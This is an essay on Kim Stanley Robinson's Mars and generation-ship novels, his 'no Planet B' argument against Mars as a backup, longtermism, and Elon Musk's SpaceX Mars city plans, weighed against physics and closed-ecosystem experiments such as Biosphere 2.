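# Kim Stanley Robinson on Mars colonization, tech billionaires and the far future

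## Robinson, his Mars novels and the ideas he argues against

Kim Stanley Robinson (born 1952) is an American science fiction writer whose three novels about settling Mars, published between 1992 and 1996, remain the best-known fiction on the subject. Since 2015 he has argued, in a further novel and in many talks and interviews, that neither Mars nor any other world can serve as a refuge from a damaged Earth. He disagrees with Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX and wants to build a city on Mars. He also disagrees with a group of philosophies popular in Silicon Valley that judge present actions largely by their effect on the very distant future. Robinson still supports space exploration. In Martindale's *Kim Stanley Robinson Makes the Socialist Case for Space Exploration*, a 2018 interview, he proposed raising NASA's budget from about $20 billion a year to about $100 billion.

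Robinson came to science fiction through literature and left-wing politics. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at the University of California on the novelist Philip K. Dick, under the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson. In Knych's *Kim Stanley Robinson*, a round-table discussion with readers, he recalled that Jameson taught him "to regard political economy as the most important way of seeing history."

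Robinson's later novel *Aurora* (2015) follows a generation ship to the star Tau Ceti. The ship is so slow that the people who arrive are distant descendants of those who left. The plan to settle fails, and some of the travelers turn back for Earth. The book angered some of its natural readership, and the editor who introduced *A Science Critique of Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (Baxter and Benford, 2015) called it one of the summer's most controversial books. *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is set on Earth. It opens with a heat wave in India that kills some 20 million people, as Carson (2026) recounts in *Kim Stanley Robinson, Ministry For the Future (2020)*. The novel then follows an international agency that tries to speed up climate policy on behalf of people not yet born.

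### The Mars trilogy

*Red Mars* (1992), *Green Mars* (1993) and *Blue Mars* (1996) cover 187 years, from 2026 to 2212. In 2026, a mainly American and Russian expedition takes a hundred settlers to Mars. They build a first town and soon quarrel over what to do with the planet.

The settlers quarrel over terraforming, which means changing a planet's air and climate until unprotected life from Earth can live there. The scientist Sax Russell argues that life is the scarcest thing in the known universe and that people have a duty to spread it. The geologist Ann Clayborne replies that nobody has the right to remake a whole world. Those who agree with her that Mars should be left alone become the Reds, and those who want it habitable become the Greens. A United Nations agency sides with the Greens, and the work takes generations. Settlers drill deep shafts to let out heat, set off nuclear charges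 in the permafrost to free water, thicken the atmosphere with a mixture of gases and hang mirrors in orbit to add sunlight. Plants grow in the open by the second book, and there are rivers and seas by the third.

Robinson gives the politics as much room as the engineering. Corporations more powerful than most governments find ways around the treaty that is supposed to govern Mars. Martian scientists invent a treatment that lets people live for centuries, and on a crowded Earth only the privileged can get it. In 2061 the settlers rise up for independence and lose, partly because Earth's troops are more willing to kill than the rebels expected and partly because towns that must hold in their own air are easy to destroy. A second revolution succeeds in the following century, when volcanoes under the West Antarctic ice flood Earth's coasts and throw its governments into chaos. The victors write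 a constitution that lets most towns govern themselves, adopt an economy that mixes capitalism with socialism and conservation, and give the Reds a powerful environmental court as consolation.

Even in this happy version, Mars does not rescue the population of Earth. The new government agrees to admit migrants equal to a tenth of Mars's population each year, and the pressure to take more nearly starts another war.

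Newsinger (1994), reviewing *Red Mars* from the left, reported that Robinson wanted to rescue "the socialist baby from being thrown out with the Stalinist bathwater" after the Soviet Union fell. Robinson described his fictional Mars to Knych as a scale model, a place to rehearse the struggle between public and private power on Earth, with science, democracy and environmentalism on one side and "raw capitalism" on the other. The literary scholar Dan Hassler-Forest (2019) argues in *Postcapitalism in Space* that no invention in the trilogy improves life by itself; what the longevity treatment does to people depends on who owns it and who can pay.

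Robinson has declined to be identified with Ann Clayborne, though his present views may seem close to hers. He told Martindale that when he wrote the books he thought terraforming Mars would on balance be a good thing, since scientists then widely assumed that the planet was a dead rock.

### Why space enthusiasts took the novels seriously

The trilogy grew out of the same reading as the real movement to settle Mars. NASA's Viking spacecraft reached the planet in 1976 and, as Robinson told Knych, "handed Mars to us on a plate." He read about it for thirteen years before he began writing in 1989. Much of what he read came from a circle of students at the University of Colorado who ran conferences called The Case for Mars and published the papers. The circle included Chris McKay, later a planetary scientist at NASA, and Robert Zubrin, later the founder of the Mars Society, which campaigns for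 settlement. Robinson also talked to McKay. As a result, enthusiasts found their own proposals worked out in *Red Mars*.

The novels also spend long stretches on characters building toilets and sewage systems or arguing over practicalities. In Stranger's Guide's *Colonizing Mars*, the journalist Isobel Cockerell suggests that this drudgery makes the project feel within reach. Kirkus Reviews (1996) found *Blue Mars* "more textbook than novel," but that was not a drawback for readers who hoped to go to Mars. Arthur C. Clarke, the author of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, said *Red Mars* "should be required reading for the colonists of the next century." In the *Book Review* of the novel published by the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, the reviewer disagreed with Robinson's politics but admired nearly everything else, and thought his Martian landscapes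 "still hold up well" against later discoveries. The podcast host Joel McKinnon credits the trilogy with leading him "and countless others" to dream of living on Mars. The California public radio station CapRadio wrote in *Are We Going to Mars* (2017) that Robinson "likely knows more about Mars than almost anyone outside of NASA."

This is good evidence that the novels were carefully researched and influential. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could carry out the project, because the praise is mostly for the scenery and practical detail, and the novels' science dates from the era of the Viking missions.

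In the Stranger's Guide article, Cockerell asked Robinson whether the books had influenced Musk. Robinson replied that readers bring their own experience to a novel and are its "co-creators." On that view Musk is a co-creator of his own Mars, and Robinson allowed that he "might have got some ideas" from the trilogy. This is a guess unless Musk has confirmed that he read the books. The dates allow it, since Musk was a student when *Red Mars* appeared, and Cockerell thinks it probable. The debt to science fiction that she can document is to Douglas Adams. Musk wants to name the first settlers' ship *Heart of Gold*, after the one in Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

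Robinson added that he is "not responsible for the ideas that people come to." He says much the same of novels in general, and told Knych that a writer throws a book out like a roll of the dice and leaves readers to re-create it in their own minds. But he does not think fiction is harmless or idle. In the same conversation with Cockerell, he credited the astronomer Percival Lowell's mistaken belief in Martian canals with inspiring the German rocket amateurs, including Wernher von Braun, whose work led to the Moon landings.

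### Musk's city and the backup argument

*Silicon Valley's sci-fi dreams of colonizing Mars* (Cockerell, 2024) quotes a 2015 statement in which Musk gave two reasons for wanting "a self-sustaining civilization" on Mars. The first is defensive. He wants to make sure that "the light of consciousness as we know it" does not go out. The second is the "amazing adventure" of it, which people who stay on Earth could enjoy vicariously.

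An expedition, or a small base that crews visit and leave, would be enough for adventure. The defensive reason requires a self-sufficient settlement that would survive if supplies from Earth stopped for good, because a base that depended on those supplies would not protect anyone against the loss of Earth, however many people lived there.

Musk's defensive reason is a version of the backup argument, that a settlement beyond Earth would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. The idea is older than SpaceX. Wismayer (2026) recounts in *The Mars Delusion* that advocates have for decades promoted a Martian settlement as an "insurance policy" or a "lifeboat" against human folly or an asteroid strike. Musk himself has mentioned a third world war. Strickland, a space advocate, replies to Robinson in *The Earth, space settlement, and the hard drive analogy* and compares the idea to backing up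 a computer's hard drive.

A backup in this sense is meant to preserve the species, and whatever it might go on to do, rather than to evacuate Earth's population. Its supporters can accept that nearly everyone alive would die in the catastrophe. Robinson usually speaks of a "Planet B," a second world where humanity could live if Earth became uninhabitable. That suggests something larger than Musk's argument strictly needs, and some of the later disagreement between Robinson and his critics depends on which of the two they mean.

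### Longtermism

Longtermism gives a reason why the survival of the species would matter so much more than the survival of the people now in it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, set it out for general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defining it as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. He argues that future people matter morally, just as people far away in space do, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what people do today can make their lives better or worse, or prevent them from existing at all.

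The argument depends mostly on the second step. To convey the scale, MacAskill fills three pages with little human figures, each standing for ten billion people, according to *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review in The New Republic. The reviewer also distinguishes between calling the long-run future *a* key priority, which leaves room for others, and calling it *the* key priority. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have defended the second, far more demanding position, which is called "strong longtermism."

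Longtermists usually reason by expected value: they multiply how good an outcome would be by the probability that an action brings it about. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to shape the movement, worked through an example in 2013. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. The number of future lives is then

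10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

If a precaution lowers the chance of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, its expected benefit is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. By this reasoning, very small reductions in the risk of extinction outweigh very large benefits to people now alive. Bostrom uses the term "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

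In this example nobody leaves Earth. Settling other planets would multiply the numbers, and many longtermists hope for it, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A longtermist may think a city on Mars is a poor way to reduce existential risk, and someone else may want the city for the adventure without having a view about the year one million. The public link between longtermism and Mars settlement is largely due to Musk, whose defensive reason for settling Mars is a claim about extinction and who called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy."

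### Robinson's main statements, 2015 to 2026

- March 2015. Robinson says that people may one day terraform Mars, but that it will probably take much longer than in his novels, and that Mars cannot be a "backup planet." Gizmodo reported the interview, and Slashdot's *Kim Stanley Robinson Says Colonizing Mars Won't Be As Easy As He Thought* (2015) discussed it the same month. *Aurora* appears that summer.
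- October 2016. He likens Musk's plan to an old science fiction cliché, "the boy who builds a rocket to the moon in his back yard," in an interview with Bloomberg that Boing Boing (2016) picked up.
- October 2017. CapRadio interviews him under a headline that urges people to save Earth first.
- 2018. "There is no Planet B," he tells Martindale.
- 2022. He calls Mars "irrelevant to us now" and his trilogy "a good novel but not a plan for this moment," in an interview with the magazine Farsight, which Vice's *Mars Is ‘Irrelevant to Us’ If Earth Is Doomed* quotes.
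- July 2024. Cockerell's article appears. In it he dismisses longtermism as one of several "bad science fiction stories," along with transhumanism (the project of overcoming human biological limits by technology) and effective altruism (the movement, which MacAskill helped found, to do the most good per dollar or hour).
- October 2025. An interview runs as The New Indian Express' *'Mars can't save you,' says Kim Stanley Robinson* (2025).
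- Early 2026. He speaks in favor of legal safeguards for future people in Matey's *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2026).
- Spring 2026. New Scientist publishes his essay on rereading *Red Mars* in the year in which it begins. A repost, TrustMeBro's *Author of Red Mars calls ‘bullshit’ on emigrating to the planet* (2026), preserves the headline.

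## Aurora and the argument that there is no planet B

Robinson had given up on interstellar travel before he wrote *Aurora*. In November 2012, *Nature* reported that he wanted people to get over the idea, since a probe would need 28,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system (quoted in Hameed 2012). The travelers in the novel have a ship several hundred times faster than that probe, but they still fail, and their main trouble is keeping the ship's small, sealed ecosystem alive.

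### The voyage to Tau Ceti

The ship leaves the solar system in 2545 with about 2,000 people aboard. Two rings spin around a central spine to imitate gravity. Each ring holds twelve sealed cylinders, four kilometers long, and each cylinder copies the landscape and climate of a region of Earth. In their critique of the novel's science, Baxter, Benford and Miller calculate from its figures that these 24 "biomes" give the inhabitants about 96 square kilometers of ground.

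Tau Ceti is 11.9 light years away, so at a tenth of light speed the crossing would take 119 years if the ship could start and stop at once. In fact lasers near Saturn must push it for 60 years before it reaches that speed, and its own fusion rocket needs another 20 years to slow it down. If the ship gains and loses speed steadily, it averages a twentieth of light speed in both phases:

- Speeding up: 60 years × 0.05 = 3 light years
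- Slowing down: 20 years × 0.05 = 1 light year
- Cruising: (11.9 − 4) light years ÷ 0.1 = 79 years
- Whole voyage: 60 + 79 + 20 = 159 years

In the novel, the outbound voyage takes about 170 years, or some seven generations. MPR News' *'Aurora' journeys in a new direction* (2015) quotes Devi, the chief engineer, complaining, "We've been rats in a cage." She spends her life on repairs. The crops need trace elements that react with other materials and drop out of circulation. Bacteria evolve faster than the plants and animals they live in. Devi also has records of falling body weight, slower reflexes and lower test scores among the people aboard over six generations, as the review in Strange Horizons recounts.

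Their destination, Aurora, is a moon of one of the star's planets. The mission's scientists attribute the oxygen in its air to chemistry without life, so the settlers expect a lifeless but breathable world. Something "like a prion", a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold, infects and kills members of the landing party. When the survivors try to return to the ship, frightened people on board kill some of them in the airlock. The fighting spreads until the ship's artificial intelligence, which narrates most of the book, locks the doors between the biomes.

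Nearly half the settlers decide to stay and terraform a second, Mars-like moon. Terraforming could exhaust their supplies long before the air is breathable, so the rest refuel and turn back for Earth, where nobody expects them. Crops fail on the way, but the travelers survive by hibernating, using plans sent from Earth. The ship then takes twelve years to shed its remaining speed by swinging past the sun and planets.

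### Five kinds of obstacle

Robinson made the same case in his essay "Our Generation Ships Will Sink" (Boing Boing, November 2015). He sorts the obstacles into physical, biological, ecological, sociological and psychological ones. He thinks the physical ones are the easiest because engineers can at least work on them with equations they trust.

Distance is the main physical obstacle, and it makes the others worse by keeping people in space longer. A ship would be exposed to radiation that Earth's air and magnetic field largely block. The fuel could serve as a shield, but the ship burns it while slowing down. Robinson also warns that hitting an object of a couple of kilograms could be catastrophic. At a tenth of light speed, a two-kilogram object carries about 9 × 10¹⁴ joules, roughly the energy of fourteen Hiroshima bombs.

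The biological obstacles come from the crew's small population and isolation. Island populations lose genetic variety, and no newcomers would reach a ship to restore it. Bacteria evolve much faster than mammals, so the bacteria inside people would come to differ from those their ancestors carried. People on Earth constantly pick up new bacteria, and Robinson expects travelers who can't to suffer immune disorders.

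In his ecological argument, Robinson says a ship has to be a closed ecology, a sealed system of living things that recycles all its air, water and nutrients. Phosphorus tends to bind to surfaces as water carries it along, so each cycle would leave less for the crops. The crew couldn't stop the cycle to clean the system, because they would depend on it to live. Robinson points out that even Earth doesn't recycle perfectly. Carbon has built up in its rocks and oxygen in its air, and species that failed to adapt died out. The crew would have to keep every such shift small enough to survive.

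On the sociological side, the ship can feed only so many people and needs a minimum number to run it, so the community can't leave births to individual choice. Someone must also do certain jobs, even if nobody wants them. Robinson concludes that life aboard would be totalitarian under any constitution. This leads to psychological trouble, since people born on the ship would know that their ancestors had given up Earth on their behalf. One person who broke down could wreck the ship and kill everyone, so the others would have to guard against that with still tighter control.

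Robinson admits that the last two kinds are more speculative and that people adapt. Stephen Ashworth, a British advocate of space settlement, presses the point about adaptation in his reply to Robinson in *Aurora critiques*. He thinks a person from before the invention of farming would have found the prospect of modern city life just as unbearable. Robinson is also careless with scale. He says Earth has a trillion times the ship's land surface, but for the ship in *Aurora* the ratio is about 1.5 million.

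The settlers would still face difficulties after they arrived. If the new planet has life, they must find out whether it is dangerous, which they might do by getting infected. If it has none, they must terraform it with the power of a single ship, which could take centuries. Until they finish, they must live in the ship or in shelters, where they would still have to maintain a closed ecology.

Robinson also considers two ways of avoiding the long captivity. Robots could raise children from frozen embryos, but he doubts that they could bring up healthy human beings, and the children would still need the right bacteria. Adults could hibernate, but a hibernating body still ages, so hibernation extends the range of a voyage without removing the limit. His objection to hibernation is weaker than he makes it sound, because he worries about trips of a thousand light years and Tau Ceti is only twelve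 away.

### What "no Planet B" means

The Boing Boing essay concludes, "There is no Planet B! Earth is our only possible home!" By then Robinson had been saying for months that Mars was no backup planet, and the essay covers Mars as well as the stars. In a 2016 interview with the online magazine Terrain.org, he said this was "not an opinion but a scientific result."

His other statements are more guarded. His January 2016 Scientific American essay *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?* calls star travel "not an outright impossibility" but a project with very poor chances. Before trying it, he says, people must first build a civilization on Earth that can last, then practice for a long time in an ark orbiting the sun, where they could still make repairs, and send robots to inspect the nearby planetary systems. He also makes the slogan conditional, saying there is no Planet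 B if people fail to create sustainability on their own world.

In an online chat excerpted in Kimon's *There Is No Planet B!* (2016), Robinson said he did not think reaching the stars was absolutely impossible. He called it "possibly a project for the year 5000," once people have Earth and the solar system "well in hand," and thought all the problems in *Aurora* might be solvable in the very long run. This position is easier to defend than the flat claim that people can never reach the stars, and it's hard to see how both can be right. Science has shown that people can't go now, but not what they could do after three thousand more years of work.

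The Scientific American essay also adds an argument about size. An ark should be large, to keep its ecology stable, and small, to save fuel, and Robinson suspects that no size would satisfy both demands. He calls it a vicious circle that a bigger ark needs "proportionally more fuel." Ashworth replies that a large ship needs the same proportion of fuel as a small one with the same engine and route. The rocket equation bears him out:

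change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

The ship's size does not appear in it. A bigger ark costs more in total, which is a serious matter, but there is no vicious circle. Ashworth also caught a plainer mistake. Robinson wrote that Tau Ceti is 100 billion times farther away than the moon, but the correct figure is about 300 million.

By 2018 Robinson was using the phrase to argue about economics. His article *There Is No Planet B* (Robinson, 2018), written for the magazine of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, doesn't discuss other planets. It criticizes an economics that treats saving the biosphere as unprofitable. Robinson sets the slogan against Margaret Thatcher's claim that "there is no alternative" to corporate capitalism, and proposes that central banks create money to pay for restoring forests and taking carbon dioxide out of the air,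 as they did to rescue the banks after 2008. This argument requires only that people have nowhere else to live while the damage is happening, so readers can accept it without a theory of starships.

### Sealed worlds on Earth

Robinson's ecological claim is the only one that experiments can test. The best-known such experiment is Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of glass and steel in Arizona where eight people lived from September 1991 to September 1993. According to *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008), it covered 1.27 hectares and held a farm and a small rainforest, ocean, marsh, savanna and desert. Sunlight and electricity came from outside, but less than 10 percent of the air leaked in or out each year.

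In Biosphere 2, oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14.4 percent in 475 days because microbes in the soil used it faster than the plants produced it. The plants should have recovered the oxygen from the carbon dioxide that the microbes gave off, but bare concrete absorbed some of that carbon dioxide and the oxygen in it. The managers had to pump in oxygen from outside. Carbon dioxide still reached 4,500 parts per million in winter (Biosphere Foundation 2014), more than ten times the level outdoors.

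This closely resembles the kind of failure Robinson describes, in which a reaction nobody planned for takes an element out of circulation. Dempster calculated that a leak of one percent a day would have hidden the loss of oxygen, so a successful trial in a leakier building is weaker evidence than it seems. A second crew spent six months in Biosphere 2 in 1994, and nobody has run it as a fully closed system since.

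Later trials did better with simpler systems. Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, has greenhouse cabins instead of wilderness. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* describes a 105-day trial there with three people. Carbon dioxide swung between 500 and 5,000 parts per million at first, then settled below 1,000 after 60 days. The plants couldn't absorb all the carbon dioxide exhaled by three men, but they could for a crew of one man and two women.

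A longer trial began in May 2017. Two crews of four took turns living in a 160-square-meter space for 370 days, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. They grew more than 35 crops, and *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* describes the system as completely airtight. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, a 2025 review, counts the program as a successful demonstration of supplying four people with air, water and food for a year. A separate 180-day trial in Shenzhen in 2016 was less strictly sealed, and its operators let in outside air whenever oxygen fell below 19 percent, according to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*.

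Robinson's essay calls the biological and ecological problems of a starship "unsolvable," but the Chinese results suggest that word is too strong. Biosphere 2 failed for particular reasons, and designers can avoid at least one of them, bare concrete. But the longest of these runs lasted two years, little more than one percent of the voyage to Tau Ceti. No crew raised children inside, and every crew arrived from Earth with fresh bacteria and soon went back, so the slow changes that worry Devi would hardly have begun.

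Some starship enthusiasts agree that the subject needs more attention. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, criticized Project Hyperion, a design contest for a generation ship of 500 to 1,500 people, for not requiring teams to include a biologist. In *Generation Ships and their Consequences*, Tolley (2025) suggested building the ship and keeping it in the solar system for the length of a voyage so that rescuers could reach the crew. This proposal is nearly the same as Robinson's practice ark.

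### The critics at Centauri Dreams

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford accused Robinson of rigging the plot. He listed four "plot fixes": scientists misread the moon's oxygen, a disease evolves on a world with no other life, the ship's computers suddenly become wise enough to govern, and hibernation arrives just in time to bring the main characters home. Cory Doctorow had a fair answer to this kind of complaint in his review, which Alex Steffen's *Kim Stanley Robinson's "Aurora"* reproduces. He wrote that the easy colonies in other science fiction are just as contrived. This defends the book as a novel, but it also means that neither kind of story is evidence about real colonies.

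Benford's twin brother James, also a physicist, wrote the technical critique with the novelist Stephen Baxter and the neuroscientist Joseph Miller. They estimate that the ship weighs 74 million tonnes, 76 percent of it fuel, and that the lasers would need about 100,000 terawatts. The whole world uses about 18 terawatts of energy in all forms. The fusion rocket's exhaust must travel at 7 percent of light speed, according to the rocket equation. That is twice the figure in Project Daedalus, a 1978 British design for an uncrewed probe, but they think it may be possible. Fuel is a bigger difficulty, because the ship would need 22.5 million tonnes of helium-3 and the whole moon has perhaps a million. The travelers would also have to gather a similar load at Tau Ceti to get home.

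They call the final braking impossible. The ship comes back at 3 percent of light speed, or 9,000 kilometers per second, and would have to lose about 99 percent of that on its first pass to stay in the solar system. The sun's gravity can't slow it that much. They also say the ship's wilderness is far too small. A pack of ten wolves may need 35 square kilometers, and each biome sets aside about half a square kilometer.

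The novel's argument holds despite all of these objections, because each one makes the voyage harder. If the novel's physics were correct, Robinson's travelers would never have got home.

The objections to Aurora itself are stronger. Oxygen reacts with rock, as it did on Mars, so a moon without life to replenish it should have little oxygen in its air. A prion needs other proteins that it can cause to misfold, and a moon with no other life has none. Miller adds that alien organisms might just as well be unable to feed on people or infect them. The disaster that ends the settlement is therefore implausible as written, but Robinson's essay doesn't depend on it. Settlers would still have to choose between a living world with unknown dangers and a dead one that needs centuries of work.

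Ashworth offers a better way to avoid that choice. People who had lived in space habitats for generations wouldn't need a planet and could build more habitats from asteroids. But this assumes that closed ecologies can last for centuries, which nobody has yet shown.

Hibernation is the one objection that defeats the novel's argument. If people can sleep through most of a voyage, they need neither generations of captives nor a large ecology, and Baxter and colleagues point out that the settlers could have waited for the technology. Hibernation works in Robinson's own book. But the technology is still fictional, so the objection refutes one character's claim that "no starship voyage will work" without showing that any will. The critics largely agree with Robinson on the central point. They find his account of the ship's failing ecology credible and suspect that closed ecologies may prove a harder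 obstacle than propulsion.

The Scientific American essay also objects on moral grounds, comparing the people aboard the starship to laboratory animals and noting that only the first generation could have volunteered. Benford answers that emigrants have always committed their unborn children to unknown fates. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the children of most emigrants could move on or go back. Tolley likens life aboard to life on a remote Scottish island, but concedes that adventurous islanders could leave and people on a starship could not.

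### Moral hazard

Robinson's main concern is the effect he thinks the dream of other worlds has on people on Earth. The Boing Boing essay applies the idea of moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risks when one believes one is protected from the consequences. If people think they can go somewhere else after wrecking Earth, they may "get sloppy" in looking after it. Robinson wants them to know that this belief is false so that they properly value the planet they have.

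For this to happen, a good number of people, or a few powerful ones, must really believe in the refuge. Benford says he knows nobody who does, least of all among those interested in star travel. The believers must also feel protected by it. Hardly anyone alive could expect a place on a starship, so the protection would have to be the comfort of knowing that humanity will carry on somewhere. That comfort must then change what they do, for instance by making them less willing to pay for cutting emissions. One reader of Benford's review offered Musk as a counterexample, since he promotes electric cars and solar energy as well as rockets.

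Neither Robinson nor his critics cite a survey or an experiment on any of this. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by telling some people that settlers will soon be able to live on other planets, telling others that they won't, and comparing the two groups' support for climate policy. Until someone does, the moral hazard is a reasonable guess about psychology, and Benford bases his denial on people he knows.

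However, the argument holds even if star travel is possible, as long as no refuge will be ready in time for the people counting on one. If ships leave for Tau Ceti in the year 5000, they won't help with the present climate.

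## Musk's Mars plan and the backup argument

Musk wants to build a refuge on Mars, a city of a million people, much sooner than the year 5000. SpaceX made the backup argument to investors in 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company said it was aiming for "species-level redundancy" so that humanity would not suffer the "same fate as dinosaurs," according to The Independent's *SpaceX outlines plan for self-sustaining civilization on Mars* (2026).

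The board also tied Musk's pay to the city. Fortune (2026) reported that the board granted him a billion shares, which he receives only if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. On that wording, a colony of a million people could meet the Mars condition even if it depended on shipments from Earth and so couldn't serve as a backup.

### Ships and dates

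Musk has long talked of carrying about a hundred people per ship. Earth and Mars are well placed for the trip only once every 26 months, so moving a million people within twenty years would take:

- Flights: 1,000,000 people ÷ 100 per ship = 10,000
- Launch windows: 240 months ÷ 26 months = about 9
- Flights per window: 10,000 ÷ 9 = about 1,100

Cargo would add many more flights, and children born on Mars would save some. Musk's dates have moved repeatedly:

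- 2012. He says he will put a person on Mars by 2022, as Vice recalls.
- 2017. He says a crew will launch in 2024, according to WILL's *Do humans have a future on Mars?*
- Later he is "highly confident" of landing people in 2026, and then hints at 2029, Stranger's Guide reports.
- 2024. He expects an uncrewed landing in less than five years, people in less than ten, and a city in twenty or at most thirty. Wismayer remarks that this schedule seems to fit Musk's own likely lifespan.
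- February 2026. He turns SpaceX toward a city on the Moon, which he thinks might take less than ten years, against more than twenty for one on Mars.
- June 2026. SpaceX gives investors no date for the colony because it needs new and unproven technology, but aims for uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028, Fortune (2026) reports.
- December 2026. He hopes for an uncrewed landing on Mars in five or six years, which means 2031 or 2032. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports both this and the February change of plan. He also expects a Moon landing by the end of 2028, with a crew on board according to IT之家's *马斯克预测 2028 年载人登月，未来 5~6 年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026).

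In 2012, Musk said the first crewed Mars mission was ten years away, and in 2024 he said it could take up to ten years. Since then, his date for an uncrewed landing has slipped by at least two years.

SpaceX has made more progress on its rockets than on its Mars schedule. Wismayer puts the cost of launching a kilogram at more than $54,000 in the space shuttle era and about $1,500 with SpaceX. In September 2026 the company's giant Starship reached orbit for the first time and released a load of satellites, though SpaceX cut the flight short for safety (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). Two weeks later, Jones wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that Starship still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it could carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars.

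### Robinson's objections

In 2016 Bloomberg asked Robinson to imagine that Musk's first hundred passengers had taken off for Mars in 2024. He called the scenario "not believable." He said that going to Mars would take many countries, a lot of money and many years, and that Musk's version combined the boy with a rocket in his back yard and the expedition that Wernher von Braun presented on Disney television in the 1950s. When the interviewer supposed that passengers would pay $200,000 to $500,000 a seat, Robinson answered that somebody would have to select and train them, as with any astronauts. He expected them to live under an uneasy mix of law from Earth, under the Outer Space Treaty, and local decisions by direct democracy, rather than under SpaceX's rule.

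He called the idea of Mars as a lifeboat wrong "in both a practical and a moral sense." His practical reason was that people very likely need Earth's conditions for their long-term health. He didn't spell out the moral reason, but it is presumably the moral hazard he had described a year earlier in his essay on starships.

In 2018 Robinson told Martindale that nobody could single-handedly land people on Mars "just because they have a passion for it." In his view, a single backer would have to do it on the cheap, and the astronauts would bear the risk. He added that robot landers had succeeded only half the time. That was about right across all countries, but seven of NASA's first eight landers had worked, and all three that NASA and China have sent since then worked too. The figure overstates the danger for an experienced agency. It is also a poor guide to Starship's chances, since the heaviest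 of those landers weighed about a tonne.

Musk had recently suggested that people on the Moon or Mars could help humanity recover from a third world war. Robinson replied that billionaires moving to space was a science fiction plot, and that the rich "can always just move to Malibu or Davos and hire guards." This is a good reason to doubt that the rich will flee to Mars, but it doesn't answer Musk's point, which is about whether anyone survives the war.

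Robinson also made two forecasts in that interview. He expected the 2020s to pass "with nothing much happening in the Mars way," while the stories continued at full speed. He was talking about human travel, and so far he has been right. Nobody has gone to Mars, and SpaceX has yet to send a Starship. The decade has three years left, but even a cargo flight in 2028 would be only a modest exception. Robotic exploration has been busy, with American and Chinese rovers landing in 2021 and a small American helicopter flying on Mars. His second forecast was that Musk might get SpaceX involved in returning people to the Moon, which Robinson called "achievable and affordable now," and eight years later Musk prioritized the Moon over Mars.

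By early 2025 Robinson had become harsher, telling Knych that he used to think of Musk's Mars idea as a harmless hobby but now thought it a fantasy. That October he told The New Indian Express that Mars was "largely a distraction" given the situation on Earth. He has been kinder about SpaceX's rockets, though not about its plan to land people on Mars in one. In 2018 SpaceX's speed surprised him, and he said progressives should be grateful that at least one billionaire was interested in space science. Even in 2025 he called SpaceX "a good rocket company."

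### What scientists learned about Mars

Robinson gives scientific reasons for changing his mind about Mars. In an online chat about *Aurora*, he said he was still very interested in people inhabiting the planet, but that it might take thousands of years. He blamed perchlorates and a shortage of nitrogen, which he said nobody knew about when he wrote the trilogy.

Perchlorates are salts of chlorine and oxygen that interfere with the thyroid gland. NASA's Phoenix lander found them in Martian soil in 2008, at roughly half a percent by weight, or five million parts per billion. Robinson said in a 2015 talk, which Vice describes, that they can poison people at a few parts per billion. Settlers would have to keep dust out of their homes and clean any soil they used for crops. Robinson accepts that water and bacteria can break perchlorates down, so treating the soil in a greenhouse would be manageable,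 but making it safe for people to walk around outside would be an enormous problem.

All living things need nitrogen to make proteins, and it makes fires less likely by diluting the oxygen in air. The Martian atmosphere has less than one percent of Earth's pressure and is less than 3 percent nitrogen, as Viking measured in 1976. Supporters of terraforming had hoped for large deposits of nitrates in the ground, but the Curiosity rover has found them at no more than about a tenth of a percent of its samples. With enough machinery and power, a sealed town could collect the nitrogen it needs from the air, but the air doesn't hold enough for a whole terraformed planet.

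The third change concerns life on Mars. Robinson told Martindale that bacteria might live deep under the surface, perhaps descended from ones that traveled between the planets inside rocks. Space agencies sterilize their landers as far as they can, but bacteria survive inside them, and a human crew would bring far more. "People who want desperately to go to Mars don't talk about this much," he said. A settlement could ruin the search for Martian life before anyone knew whether there was any, and terraforming could wipe out any that exists.

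Radiation would affect settlers from the first day. Curiosity measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars and about 0.65 on the surface. At the surface rate, a settler living outdoors would receive about 240 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundred times the natural dose on Earth, and would reach NASA's career limit of 600 in two and a half years. A few meters of soil would block most of this radiation, so a city could be safe if its people spent nearly all their lives under cover.

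Gravity on Mars is about 38 percent of Earth's. Astronauts who spend a year in orbit come home weakened and then recover, but Robinson told Knych that "we have no idea" what Martian gravity would do. He's right about the lack of evidence, since the longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon. Martian gravity may be enough to keep adults healthy, or even children, in which case one of Robinson's main objections would disappear.

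### Research stations instead of a city

Robinson wants people on Mars to live as they do in Antarctica, which he visited in 1995. Scientists and support staff would work at a base and return home after about five years away from Earth. He told Martindale that they would be "doing science and loving life," and that after a few years the public would be no more interested in them than in the South Pole. He isn't in a hurry for this either, and would send robots to the moons of Jupiter and Saturn first.

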